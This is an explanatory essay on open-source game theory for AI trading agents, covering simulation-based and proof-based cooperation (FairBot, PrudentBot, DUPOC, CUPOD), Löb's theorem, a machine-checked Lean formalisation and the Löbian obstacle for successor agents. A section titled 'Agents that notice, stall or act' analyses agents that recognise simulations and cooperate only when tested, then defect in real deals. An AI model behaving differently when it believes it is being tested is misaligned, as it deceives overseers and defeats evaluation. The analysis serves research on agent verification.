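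Oddly, it also cooperates with a program that ships no matter what, although keeping the copper would earn it 3 instead of 2. Filan called this sad, but Oesterheld wasn't sure that it was. The opponent's owner might have drawn the program at random from a series in which the first program cooperates unconditionally, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that defects against the first may then be inside a simulation run by the second, which would then defect against it. This defence is weak if most opponents are simple programs that nobody designed with strategy in mind. The obvious fix is to simulate the opponent twice, once to see how it responds to cooperation and once to see how it responds to defection, but then every simulation starts two more.

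### Three or more players

A third player causes the same trouble. Suppose a haulier joins the deal and each ε-grounded program simulates both of the others unless it lands on its ε branch. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Let h be the probability that the whole process ever stops. A run stops if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations stop, so

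h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions for h are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that h can't exceed the second solution when ε is below 1/2. With ε at 0.01, the three programs have about a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching a decision.

A program can avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody, but not in games where the punishment has to hit the right player. In one of the paper's games, player 1 can punish only by moving money from player 2 to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have cheated or been responding to a simulated defection by player 3.

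The solution in the paper is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, its own included, on shortened versions of the sequence, so that they arrive at smaller counts.
4. It then responds to the resulting history of moves, from the opening move onwards.

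The nesting is at most T levels deep, so the programs halt with probability 1. A simulated program cannot detect that it is inside a simulation, because a shortened sequence looks like any other. The number of runs still grows rapidly, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite, but most of the runs are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, they need only one run per player for each step of the history, which makes the expected running time finite.

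A folk theorem holds for programs of this kind when they have shared randomness. They can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their moves using the shared random numbers.

Without shared randomness, programs that use the others' code only by running it cannot achieve some outcomes. The proof excludes programs that loop forever as a punishment. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A defector takes 14, and the pirates who cooperated get nothing. Up to two pirates can do this, and pirate 1 has priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers together enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

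Pirate 1 therefore gets 14 from defecting unless both of the others detect it and hire lawyers. If each pirate's program draws its own random numbers, they detect it independently. Suppose pirate 1 uses her own random numbers to defect three times in four, and each of the others responds three times in four, which is the best the ε-grounded programs can do. When she defects, both of the others hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and she averages about 11.2 pieces. When she cooperates, she averages about 9.4. Overall she gets 10.75, more than the 10 from honest cooperation. If the others punish her by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, she gets about 10.66. Ten pieces each is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs. Three CliqueBots sustain it easily, because both honest pirates read the same altered text.

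The swap doesn't have this problem, because each owner's payoff is the sum of two separate effects, one from the goods received and one from the goods sent. For such games, the paper proves a folk theorem that needs no shared randomness and holds for any number of players. So the gap matters for deals where punishment works only if several parties carry it out together.

### Paying to simulate

In all these results, simulation is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other for a fee. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000, including Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant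 to defect, so she doesn't use it.

Bobble then shares some of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. There is now an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, which makes Alice indifferent between checking and blind trust, because a check costs her $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected. Alice checks five times in six, which makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating, which gains it $25,000, and defecting, which gains it $150,000 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

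Making checking cheaper doesn't lead Alice to check more often, because t depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Instead, Bobble defects less often. If checking cost $1,000, it would defect only 1 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, Alice does better to walk away if checking costs more than $20,000. As with program games, a bad equilibrium also remains, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without checking.

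Kovařík and colleagues prove that, if simulation takes few enough resources, it allows an outcome that is better for both players in any game where the only obstacle is lack of trust in the player who can be simulated (given a mild condition on ties between payoffs). This result doesn't cover the swap, because the paper assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply to everything is to defect. If the shipyard's agent learns that the steel is on its way, it keeps the copper. The ε-grounded program avoids this problem because its rule to copy the opponent's move is in the submitted text, where the opponent's program can find it.

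Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, two people consider starting a business together, and one of them would put the profits in a password-protected account. If the other can simulate that person's choice of password, they can take the money, so the person who would choose the password refuses to start the business. A company whose trading agent holds secrets, such as its lowest acceptable price, has a similar reason to prefer that nobody else can run a copy of the agent.

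### Agents that notice, stall or act

In the theory, an opponent can't behave differently in a simulation than in the real game, because the ε-grounded program runs it on exactly the text it reads in the real game, and the same input produces the same behaviour. Other kinds of test lack this protection. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, considers a program that tests its opponent by running it against an unconditional cooperator. The opponent reads the cooperator's code, recognises the test and cooperates, then defects against the program that set the test.

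A real agent may have information besides the other program's text, such as a clock, a network connection or a memory of earlier deals. Suppose the cable maker's agent recognises a simulation with probability d, ships only when it recognises one, and never mistakes a real deal for a simulation. It then keeps its steel in every real deal, while the shipyard's ε-grounded agent ships with probability ε + (1 − ε)d. The cable maker expects 3[ε + (1 − ε)d]. With ε at 0.01, this is more than 2 once d is above about 66 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile for an agent that can spot two simulations in three. Kovařík and colleagues expect that keeping agents from telling simulations from real deals will become harder as situations grow more complicated and the agents more capable.

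Limited running time is another difficulty. The forum post also describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second, copies the answer if there is one, and defects otherwise. Suppose one second is enough for 100 runs of an ε-grounded program. With ε at 0.01, the chance that none of the 100 runs takes the ε branch is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The two programs then defect against each other, although both would have cooperated if the simulation had finished. Raising ε to 0.1 increases the shipyard's loss to an unconditional defector from €10 to €100 per deal, but it reduces the chance of this failure to about 3 in 100,000, so a very small ε is probably a mistake when time is short.

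Another way to save time, which a commenter on the post suggests, is to give each program a budget of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the simulations it starts. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan that a clever compiler could detect when two ε-grounded programs are facing each other and determine that they will cooperate, without running the nested simulations. That works only for programs the compiler recognises. If each run is a large language model working on a deal for a minute, 100 nested runs take 100 minutes.

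Finally, a program in a program game only outputs a move, so running it is harmless. But a trading agent acts while it is still deciding. It may query the warehouse, reserve a lorry or write to a supplier, so a hundred nested runs could reserve a hundred lorries. The shipyard would have to isolate the simulated agent and supply stand-ins for everything it contacts. Those stand-ins are also the agent's best chance of noticing the simulation, for example if the warehouse answers every query instantly and has never run out of anything.

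## Cooperation by proving what the other program will do

The shipyard's agent can also work out what the cable maker's agent will do without running it, by proving a theorem about its code. No simulated agent then reserves lorries, and there is no simulation to notice. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program of this kind that they call FairBot:

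```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA). If the cable maker submits a program that always ships, a proof of this is easy to find, so FairBot ships too. If it submits one that always keeps its steel, there is no proof that the program ships, assuming PA is sound, so FairBot keeps the copper.

If both owners submit FairBot, the two agents cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is harder to see. Each agent ships if and only if there is a proof that the other ships. Both agents shipping would fit this rule, but both keeping their goods seems to fit it too. The same two outcomes are consistent for two programs that simulate and copy each other, but those programs run forever.

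### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □X for the statement "there is a proof of X". Proofs have code numbers, just as programs do, so □X is itself a statement about whole numbers, and PA can prove things about it. The arrow in X → Y means "if X, then Y". The argument needs three facts about □:

1. If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because checking a proof is a finite calculation and PA can reproduce any finite calculation.
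2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because a proof of X → Y and a proof of X together give a proof of Y.
3. PA proves □X → □□X, which is fact 1 stated inside the system.

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

This is surprising because □X → X means only that if PA can prove X, then X is true. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory. If PA could prove that the conjecture is true if it has a proof, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove the conjecture itself, whether or not the conjecture is true. So PA proves □X → X only for statements that it proves anyway. When X is a contradiction, □X → X amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the same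 limit makes it hard for one reasoner to prove that another's reasoning is sound (the Löbian obstacle).

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then X". A technique of Gödel's produces such a sentence for any X, much as a program can contain a description of its own text. Suppose that PA proves □X → X. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. Ψ → (□Ψ → X), by the construction of Ψ.
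2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → X), from line 1 by facts 1 and 2.
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □X), from line 2 by fact 2.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by fact 3.
5. □Ψ → □X, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □Ψ → X, from line 5 and the assumption that □X → X.
7. Ψ, because line 6 is equivalent to Ψ.
8. □Ψ, from line 7 by fact 1.
9. X, from lines 6 and 8.

### Two FairBots

Let A be the statement that the shipyard's FairBot cooperates with the cable maker's, and let B be the statement that the cable maker's cooperates with the shipyard's. According to the code, A holds if and only if □B holds, and B holds if and only if □A holds. PA then proves:

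1. □B → A and □A → B, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both agents ship, and because of it, both do. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, so a proof that both agents defect would not cause either to defect.

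The derivation depends only on the rule each program follows, so two FairBots still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages or have different comments. Two CliqueBots with those differences would keep their goods.

FairBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It ships only if there is a proof that the opponent ships, and if PA is sound, the opponent then does ship. The cable maker can therefore never get 3 against FairBot. It gets 2 if both ship and at most 0 otherwise, so it can't do better than to submit FairBot too, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

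The cable maker's agent cannot wait until the shipyard's agent has found its proof and then keep the steel. Critch considers two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment. Although what one computer prints has no effect on the other, a program that printed "defect" to take advantage of this would not be FairBot. The statement that it cooperates would be false, so the other program's search would have found no proof of it.

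### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates no matter what, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They imagine someone with a cold who goes out and infects friends, to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. The virus would have "cooperated" anyway, so the patient owes it nothing. They repair the fault with PrudentBot:

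```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program,
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the second check and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it can't be exploited, for the same reason FairBot can't.

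The second check needs the extra axiom. When PrudentBot faces FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but this doesn't rule out a proof that it cooperates, since an inconsistent system would prove both. Ruling that out requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove but PA+1 has as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could never confirm that FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both of them. Once the second check succeeds, PrudentBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does, so the derivation for two FairBots applies.

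The check also has to involve a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program whose choice depends only on how the opponent acts toward it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. The paper also describes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. For any two programs in this family that behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. The paper defends PrudentBot on the grounds that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot that arose naturally.

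### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search has no limit, so against DefectBot it would never end. Critch gave the program a limit of k characters per proof and proved a version of Löb's theorem for it, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Critch and colleagues call the limited program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
if there is a proof of at most k characters
   that the opponent cooperates with this program: cooperate
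otherwise: defect
```

For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate, though most people expect them to defect. They reason that each program needs a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain the whole chain. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. In later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95 per cent predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

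The notation □ₖX means "X has a proof of at most k characters", and X(k) is a statement about the number k. If PA proves the general statement that □ₖX(k) → X(k) for all k, then PA proves X(k) for every k above some threshold. For DUPOC, X(k) is the statement "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". If this has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds and both copies cooperate once k is large enough.

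The regress is harmless because a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines containing k, which has about log₂ k binary digits, or 30 for a billion. As k grows, the limit on proof length therefore soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Critch proves that any two programs, even ones with different code and different limits, cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Both limits must be large enough, and they must also grow with the length of the opponent's code because proving things about a longer program takes longer.

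### The program that gives the benefit of the doubt

CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks more generous than DUPOC. It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. If its proof system is sound, it defects only against opponents that also defect, so it never exploits anyone. DUPOC guarantees only that it won't be exploited itself. Critch and colleagues show that for large k two CUPODs defect against each other, though one would expect them to get on better than two DUPOCs. The proof is the same as for DUPOC, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If there is a short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy, CUPOD finds it and defects, so by the bounded theorem it does defect.

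The default move therefore has the opposite effect from what the programmer probably intended. Critch and colleagues apply this to companies and other institutions, which they model as programs. An institution about to reveal its inner workings should first replace any policy like CUPOD's with one like DUPOC's.

The surprising results extend to programs that randomise their moves. In a randomised version of DUPOC, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When k is large and q is at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80 per cent if q is 0.9.

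Another program in the paper, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), looks for a proof of the claim that the shipyard needed at the outset, "if I ship, it ships". CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself, even though two CIMCICs might seem stuck, each ready to ship if the other will.

### A shorter proof with Payor's lemma

The sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is hard to relate to anything the agents do, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that the theorem has a proof without it. A lemma named after James Payor gets rid of Ψ in another way, by changing the program. Let E be the statement that both agents cooperate. The new program is:

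```
if there is a proof of "□E → E": cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

In words, it cooperates if it can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. If both owners submit this program, the code gives □(□E → E) → E. Payor's lemma is that whenever PA proves a statement of this form, it also proves E:

1. E → (□E → E), because if E is true, it is true whatever else holds.
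2. □E → □(□E → E), from line 1 by facts 1 and 2.
3. □E → E, from line 2 and the code.
4. □(□E → E), from line 3 by fact 1.
5. E, from line 4 and the code.

This takes five lines instead of nine and doesn't need fact 3. It works unchanged if a haulier joins the deal and E becomes the statement that all three cooperate. The new program also cooperates with FairBot, by nearly the same steps.

The natural argument that the new program is unexploitable still uses Löb's theorem. If the program cooperates, PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves E, and by soundness E is true, so the opponent cooperates as well.

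### DUPOC against CUPOD

If the shipyard submits DUPOC and the cable maker submits CUPOD, DUPOC should defect and CUPOD should cooperate, according to a conjecture that Critch and colleagues made but couldn't prove. If the two programs were exact mirror images, they would make opposite moves, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But the symmetry may not be exact, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof checker. For example, if the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a statement about one move might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other, which could change the outcome when proof length is limited.

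Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by fixing a proof system in which the exchange makes no difference. They add two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom which states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Exchanging the moves everywhere in DUPOC, including in the statement it searches for, produces CUPOD, and the reverse.
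2. A search for a statement succeeds exactly if a search for the exchanged statement succeeds under the same limit.
3. So whatever DUPOC does against CUPOD, CUPOD does the opposite against DUPOC.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k. A statement refers to a program by its code number, and an ordinary number does not change when the two symbols are swapped. The paper therefore gives each program a name that contains both symbols, so that swapping them turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. The result holds only for this proof system. In a system that fixes the numbers for the two moves, the gap remains.

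The table shows how DUPOC and CUPOD fare for large k, with the move of the program on the left first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

The programs behave identically against the two simplest opponents. An owner who tested them only against those opponents would not learn that one program loses the copper to DUPOC and defects against a copy of itself.

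Duclaux and colleagues also refute the claim by Critch and colleagues, given as the answer to an exercise in the 2022 paper, that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Once k is large enough, it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would yield a proof of the statement it searches for, and finding that proof would make it defect. By the bounded theorem, it therefore does defect. CIMCIC doesn't have this flaw. A proof that CIMCIC defects would lead it to a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", which would make it cooperate, so in a sound system CIMCIC can't find a proof that it defects.

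### 159,000 lines of Lean

Mistakes like this are a good reason to check proofs by machine. Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and main statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months.

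About 96,000 lines of the Lean proof show that the system can verify its own proofs using proofs of limited length, which the bounded theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that if a statement has a proof of k characters, the system can confirm this with a proof whose length is proportional to k. The Lean proof establishes a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

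Language models wrote most of the proofs, but as in proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. The trusted base consists of the kernel, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic, and ten definitions, such as that of the length of a proof. A sceptical reader would have to check that the ten definitions mean what the paper claims, which is much less work than reading 159,000 lines.

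### When a search has to fail

The Lean code covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself, and settles 69 of them. In the other nine, one program cooperates or defects only because its search fails, and the other program would have to prove that failure.

It is tempting to assume that if a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails, a proof of at most k characters can establish that it fails. The following program shows that this isn't always so:

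```
if there is a proof of at most k characters
   that this program defects against its copy: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If the search found a proof that the program defects, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. So the search fails and the program defects. No proof of at most k characters can establish this failure and the resulting defection, because the search would have found it and the program would have cooperated. Proving that a search failed can therefore require a longer proof than any the search considered.

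In one of the open pairings, DUPOC meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's source code is identical to CUPOD's. DUPOC's code is different, so the program finds no proof and cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k characters, that the other program's search through proofs of up to k characters will fail. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects while the other program cooperates.

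Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine cases to one question about proof length, which they call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any given n by checking every string of up to n characters, but such a proof is exponentially long. The open question is whether there is a proof of only about n characters. Logicians have shown that the length must be at least n to some fixed positive power, which doesn't settle the question. If DUPOC found the proof it needs in the example, the system could prove Con(n), for n close to k, in about k characters. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has established whether it can.

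PrudentBot runs into the same problem. The unlimited version avoids it by using PA+1 for its second check. In the bounded version, PA can already prove Con(n) and the difficulty is the length of the proof, so a stronger system isn't the obvious remedy. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with the limit k for both checks. It exploits CooperateBot as intended, but whether it cooperates with DUPOC or its own copy depends on the bounded consistency problem. If the short proofs don't exist, it defects against both. A program meant to improve on DUPOC could therefore get 0 where two DUPOCs get 2 each.

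### Search costs, proof systems and defaults

DUPOC is impractical to run as written because it tries every string in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. According to Critch and colleagues, however, the theorem does not depend on the search order. If the proof of mutual cooperation comes first on the list, both programs find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. The cable maker could send a proof with its program, and the shipyard's agent could try that proof first.

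This works for searches that succeed. Against DefectBot there is no proof of cooperation to find, so DUPOC defects only after going through the whole list. A real agent would have to give up after a few seconds, so it would cooperate only if it reached the right proof by then. The theorems guarantee that a threshold for k exists but don't give its value, so an owner can't conclude from them that a limit of, say, a billion characters is enough. The exponential search is a smaller obstacle than it looks, but an owner who wants to use DUPOC still needs an actual proof, of known length, for the counterparts it is likely to meet.

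Two FairBots can cooperate even if their owners use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues show that it is enough for the two systems to share a common core to which Löb's theorem applies. Both systems must be able to prove the core's theorems, and the core must be able to prove that they can. The rest of the two systems may even conflict. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

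But that last axiom is presumably false, and a FairBot that relies on it can be exploited. Suppose the cable maker submits a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and ships only if it finds one. If PA is consistent, this program never ships. The shipyard's agent uses the axiom to prove that the program does ship, and so sends the copper. An agent's protection against exploitation therefore depends on whether its own proof system is sound, whatever system the counterpart uses.

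I think the strongest objection in practice is that small changes in a definition can reverse the outcome. Faster computers would not easily fix this.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, but exchanging two words in the rule turns it into CUPOD, whose copies defect against each other. Using PA instead of PA+1 for one check stops PrudentBot from cooperating with its own copy. DIMCID looks like a sensible precaution against exploitation, but it always defects, just as DefectBot does. Three specialists missed this in an example they considered easy. An owner who writes such a program therefore can't rely on reading the rule and judging it reasonable. The owner needs a machine-checked outcome for each kind of opponent the program is likely to meet, including a copy of itself.

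## Trusting another system's reasoning

When one FairBot proves that another will ship, it predicts one move in one deal. Suppose the shipyard's agent can hand all its trading to a newer, faster agent, which will decide on offers that nobody has made yet. The old agent can't check each of those decisions, and if it could work them all out in advance, the shipyard wouldn't need the new agent. So before handing over the trading, the old agent has to trust the new agent's conclusions without knowing what they will be.

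The same problem arises between strangers, for example if the cable maker's agent has standing permission to use the shipyard's copper whenever it concludes that the terms are met. It also arises when an AI system that can rewrite its own code has to decide whether to run the new version. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) name reasoning about a smarter successor after Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. They argue that this reasoning has to be abstract, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have listed its moves in advance, but they had good reasons to expect strong ones.

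### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that work on the same principles, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents in the paper take an action only after proving that it serves their goal.

Suppose the shipyard's old and new agents both use Peano Arithmetic (PA), together with a description of the trading world, and carry out an act x if and only if there is a proof that x is safe. As before, □ means "there is a proof that". The old agent tries to approve the new one as follows:

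1. The new agent does x only if □(x is safe). The old agent can read this in the code.
2. Handing over is safe if the new agent does x only when x is safe, for every x.
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, the old agent needs "□(x is safe) → x is safe" for every x.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this for a given x only if it proves that x is safe.
5. Some acts are unsafe, such as giving all the copper away, and PA can prove that they are. For such an act, line 3 amounts to the claim that PA has no proof that the act is safe.
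6. This claim would imply that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove unless it is inconsistent.

The old agent therefore has to refuse the handover, even though the new agent follows the same rule as the old one. This is called the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't come from any flaw in the new agent, and a person who read the same code and believed PA to be sound would approve the handover. FairBots avoid the obstacle because each needs to prove only one statement and never has to prove that provable statements in general are true.

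If the old agent had an axiom that everything it can prove is true, then by Löb's theorem its system would prove every statement. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with a chain of agents, one of which has to press a button. The same thing could happen if the shipyard had to pay a fee and could pay it on any night. Tonight's agent may leave the fee unpaid if it can prove that somebody will pay it eventually. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the fee gets paid, and that such proofs are always right, so it can leave the matter until tomorrow. Each later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever pays the fee.

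*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains a milder form of the obstacle, which affects single conclusions. Suppose the new agent only searches for proofs and reports that it has found a proof that a certain deal is safe. The old agent then knows that a proof exists, but it can't conclude that the deal is safe. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. This takes little work if the proof is short, and recipients of proof-carrying code do it anyway. But an agent may have a short proof that a proof exists when the proof itself would be astronomically long.

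Weaver points out two gaps in the obvious fix, which is to let an agent act on "there is a proof that x is safe" as if it were "x is safe". An agent might prove "either x is safe or there is a proof that x is safe" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that every case of a general rule has a proof, yet be unable to prove the rule itself.

### Weaker successors

The old agent can approve the new one if it uses a stronger proof system. PA+1, which PrudentBot used, has the consistency of PA as an axiom, and PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. Assume that the safety claims are all like "no copper ever leaves without a matching payment", which a single counterexample would refute. PA can confirm any counterexample by calculation. If it proved a false claim of this kind, it could therefore also disprove the claim, and it would be inconsistent. So an agent that knows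 PA to be consistent can trust PA's proofs of such claims, and the same goes for PA+1. Three agents could then follow one another:

1. The first agent uses PA+2. One of its axioms is that PA+1 is consistent, so it approves a successor that uses PA+1.
2. The second agent uses PA+1 and approves a successor that uses PA.
3. The third agent uses PA. It can't prove PA consistent, so it can't approve another agent that uses PA.

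An agent that starts with PA+n can pass control down n times before the chain reaches PA. Starting from an infinite level still gives a finite chain. An agent with the axioms of PA+n for every finite n can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and that level limits how many more times control can be passed down.

Each successor also proves less than the one before, so it has to turn down deals that its predecessor would have recognised as safe. For example, PA+1 proves that no number encodes a contradiction in PA, while PA can only prove this for each number separately. The shipyard, however, replaces its agent to get a more capable one.

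### Comparing a successor with oneself

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, reduces the problem to a puzzle. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor that those accept, and so on. A program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself wins, but it is as fragile as CliqueBot. Another program says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y wins. This program also wins, but because of the Löbian obstacle it doesn't accept itself.

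One might try having X accept Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate:

1. If X accepts Y and X wins, then Y wins, by the definition of winning.
2. So "X accepts Y" implies "if X wins, then Y wins".
3. A proof that X accepts Y would therefore give a proof of "if X wins, then Y wins", and X would accept Y.
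4. By Löb's theorem, X accepts Y.

The version that works counts the steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y can't lose within n steps if X can't. X accepts itself because this condition is trivially true when Y is X. If PA is sound, X also wins. X can't lose in one step because it takes the chocolate. Therefore no program it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose within two steps, and so on for every n.

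*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good. A program that accepts exactly the successors for which such a proof exists meets this definition automatically. It has to show only that future proofs will exist, not that they will be correct. This approach is brittle, according to the post, because the program rejects a harmless variant of itself that accepts a successor when there is a proof that a proof of the successor's goodness exists.

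With either repair, the program approves itself but still can't prove that it wins. Its owner can prove this by assuming that PA is sound. That seems acceptable, since anyone who relies on proofs has to assume this anyway. But it is the owner who trusts the program, and does so once, when choosing the design. If the cable maker's agent follows some unrelated rule, the shipyard's agent still needs a proof that it compares well, and there may not be one.

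### Countdowns that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents two ways to build an endless chain of agents whose strength never falls below a fixed level. In the first, agent number n uses a system with an axiom stating that, unless n encodes a contradiction in standard set theory, everything the next agent's system proves is true. Each agent can check its own number by calculation, so it trusts the next agent. It can't prove that every number passes the check, which keeps it from concluding that its own system is sound. The drawback is that the first agent's system proves that some number fails the check, and hence that standard set theory is inconsistent.

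Fallenstein found the second, the parametric construction, in which all the agents use the same system. This system has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Its special axiom is that, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Agents look for proofs that an act is safe for κ steps. If the new agent has such a proof, the old agent can conclude that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover takes one step, so the old agent only needs the act to be safe for the remaining κ − 1.

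The system must never prove that κ is greater than 0. If it did, it would trust all its own proofs of statements that don't mention κ, and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent. Every approval is therefore conditional on κ being greater than 0. But the axioms hold for any value of κ, so someone outside the system can set κ to a million or a billion and conclude that the chain is safe for that long. The construction keeps every agent at full strength, but it's hard to say what an agent's beliefs about κ would mean.

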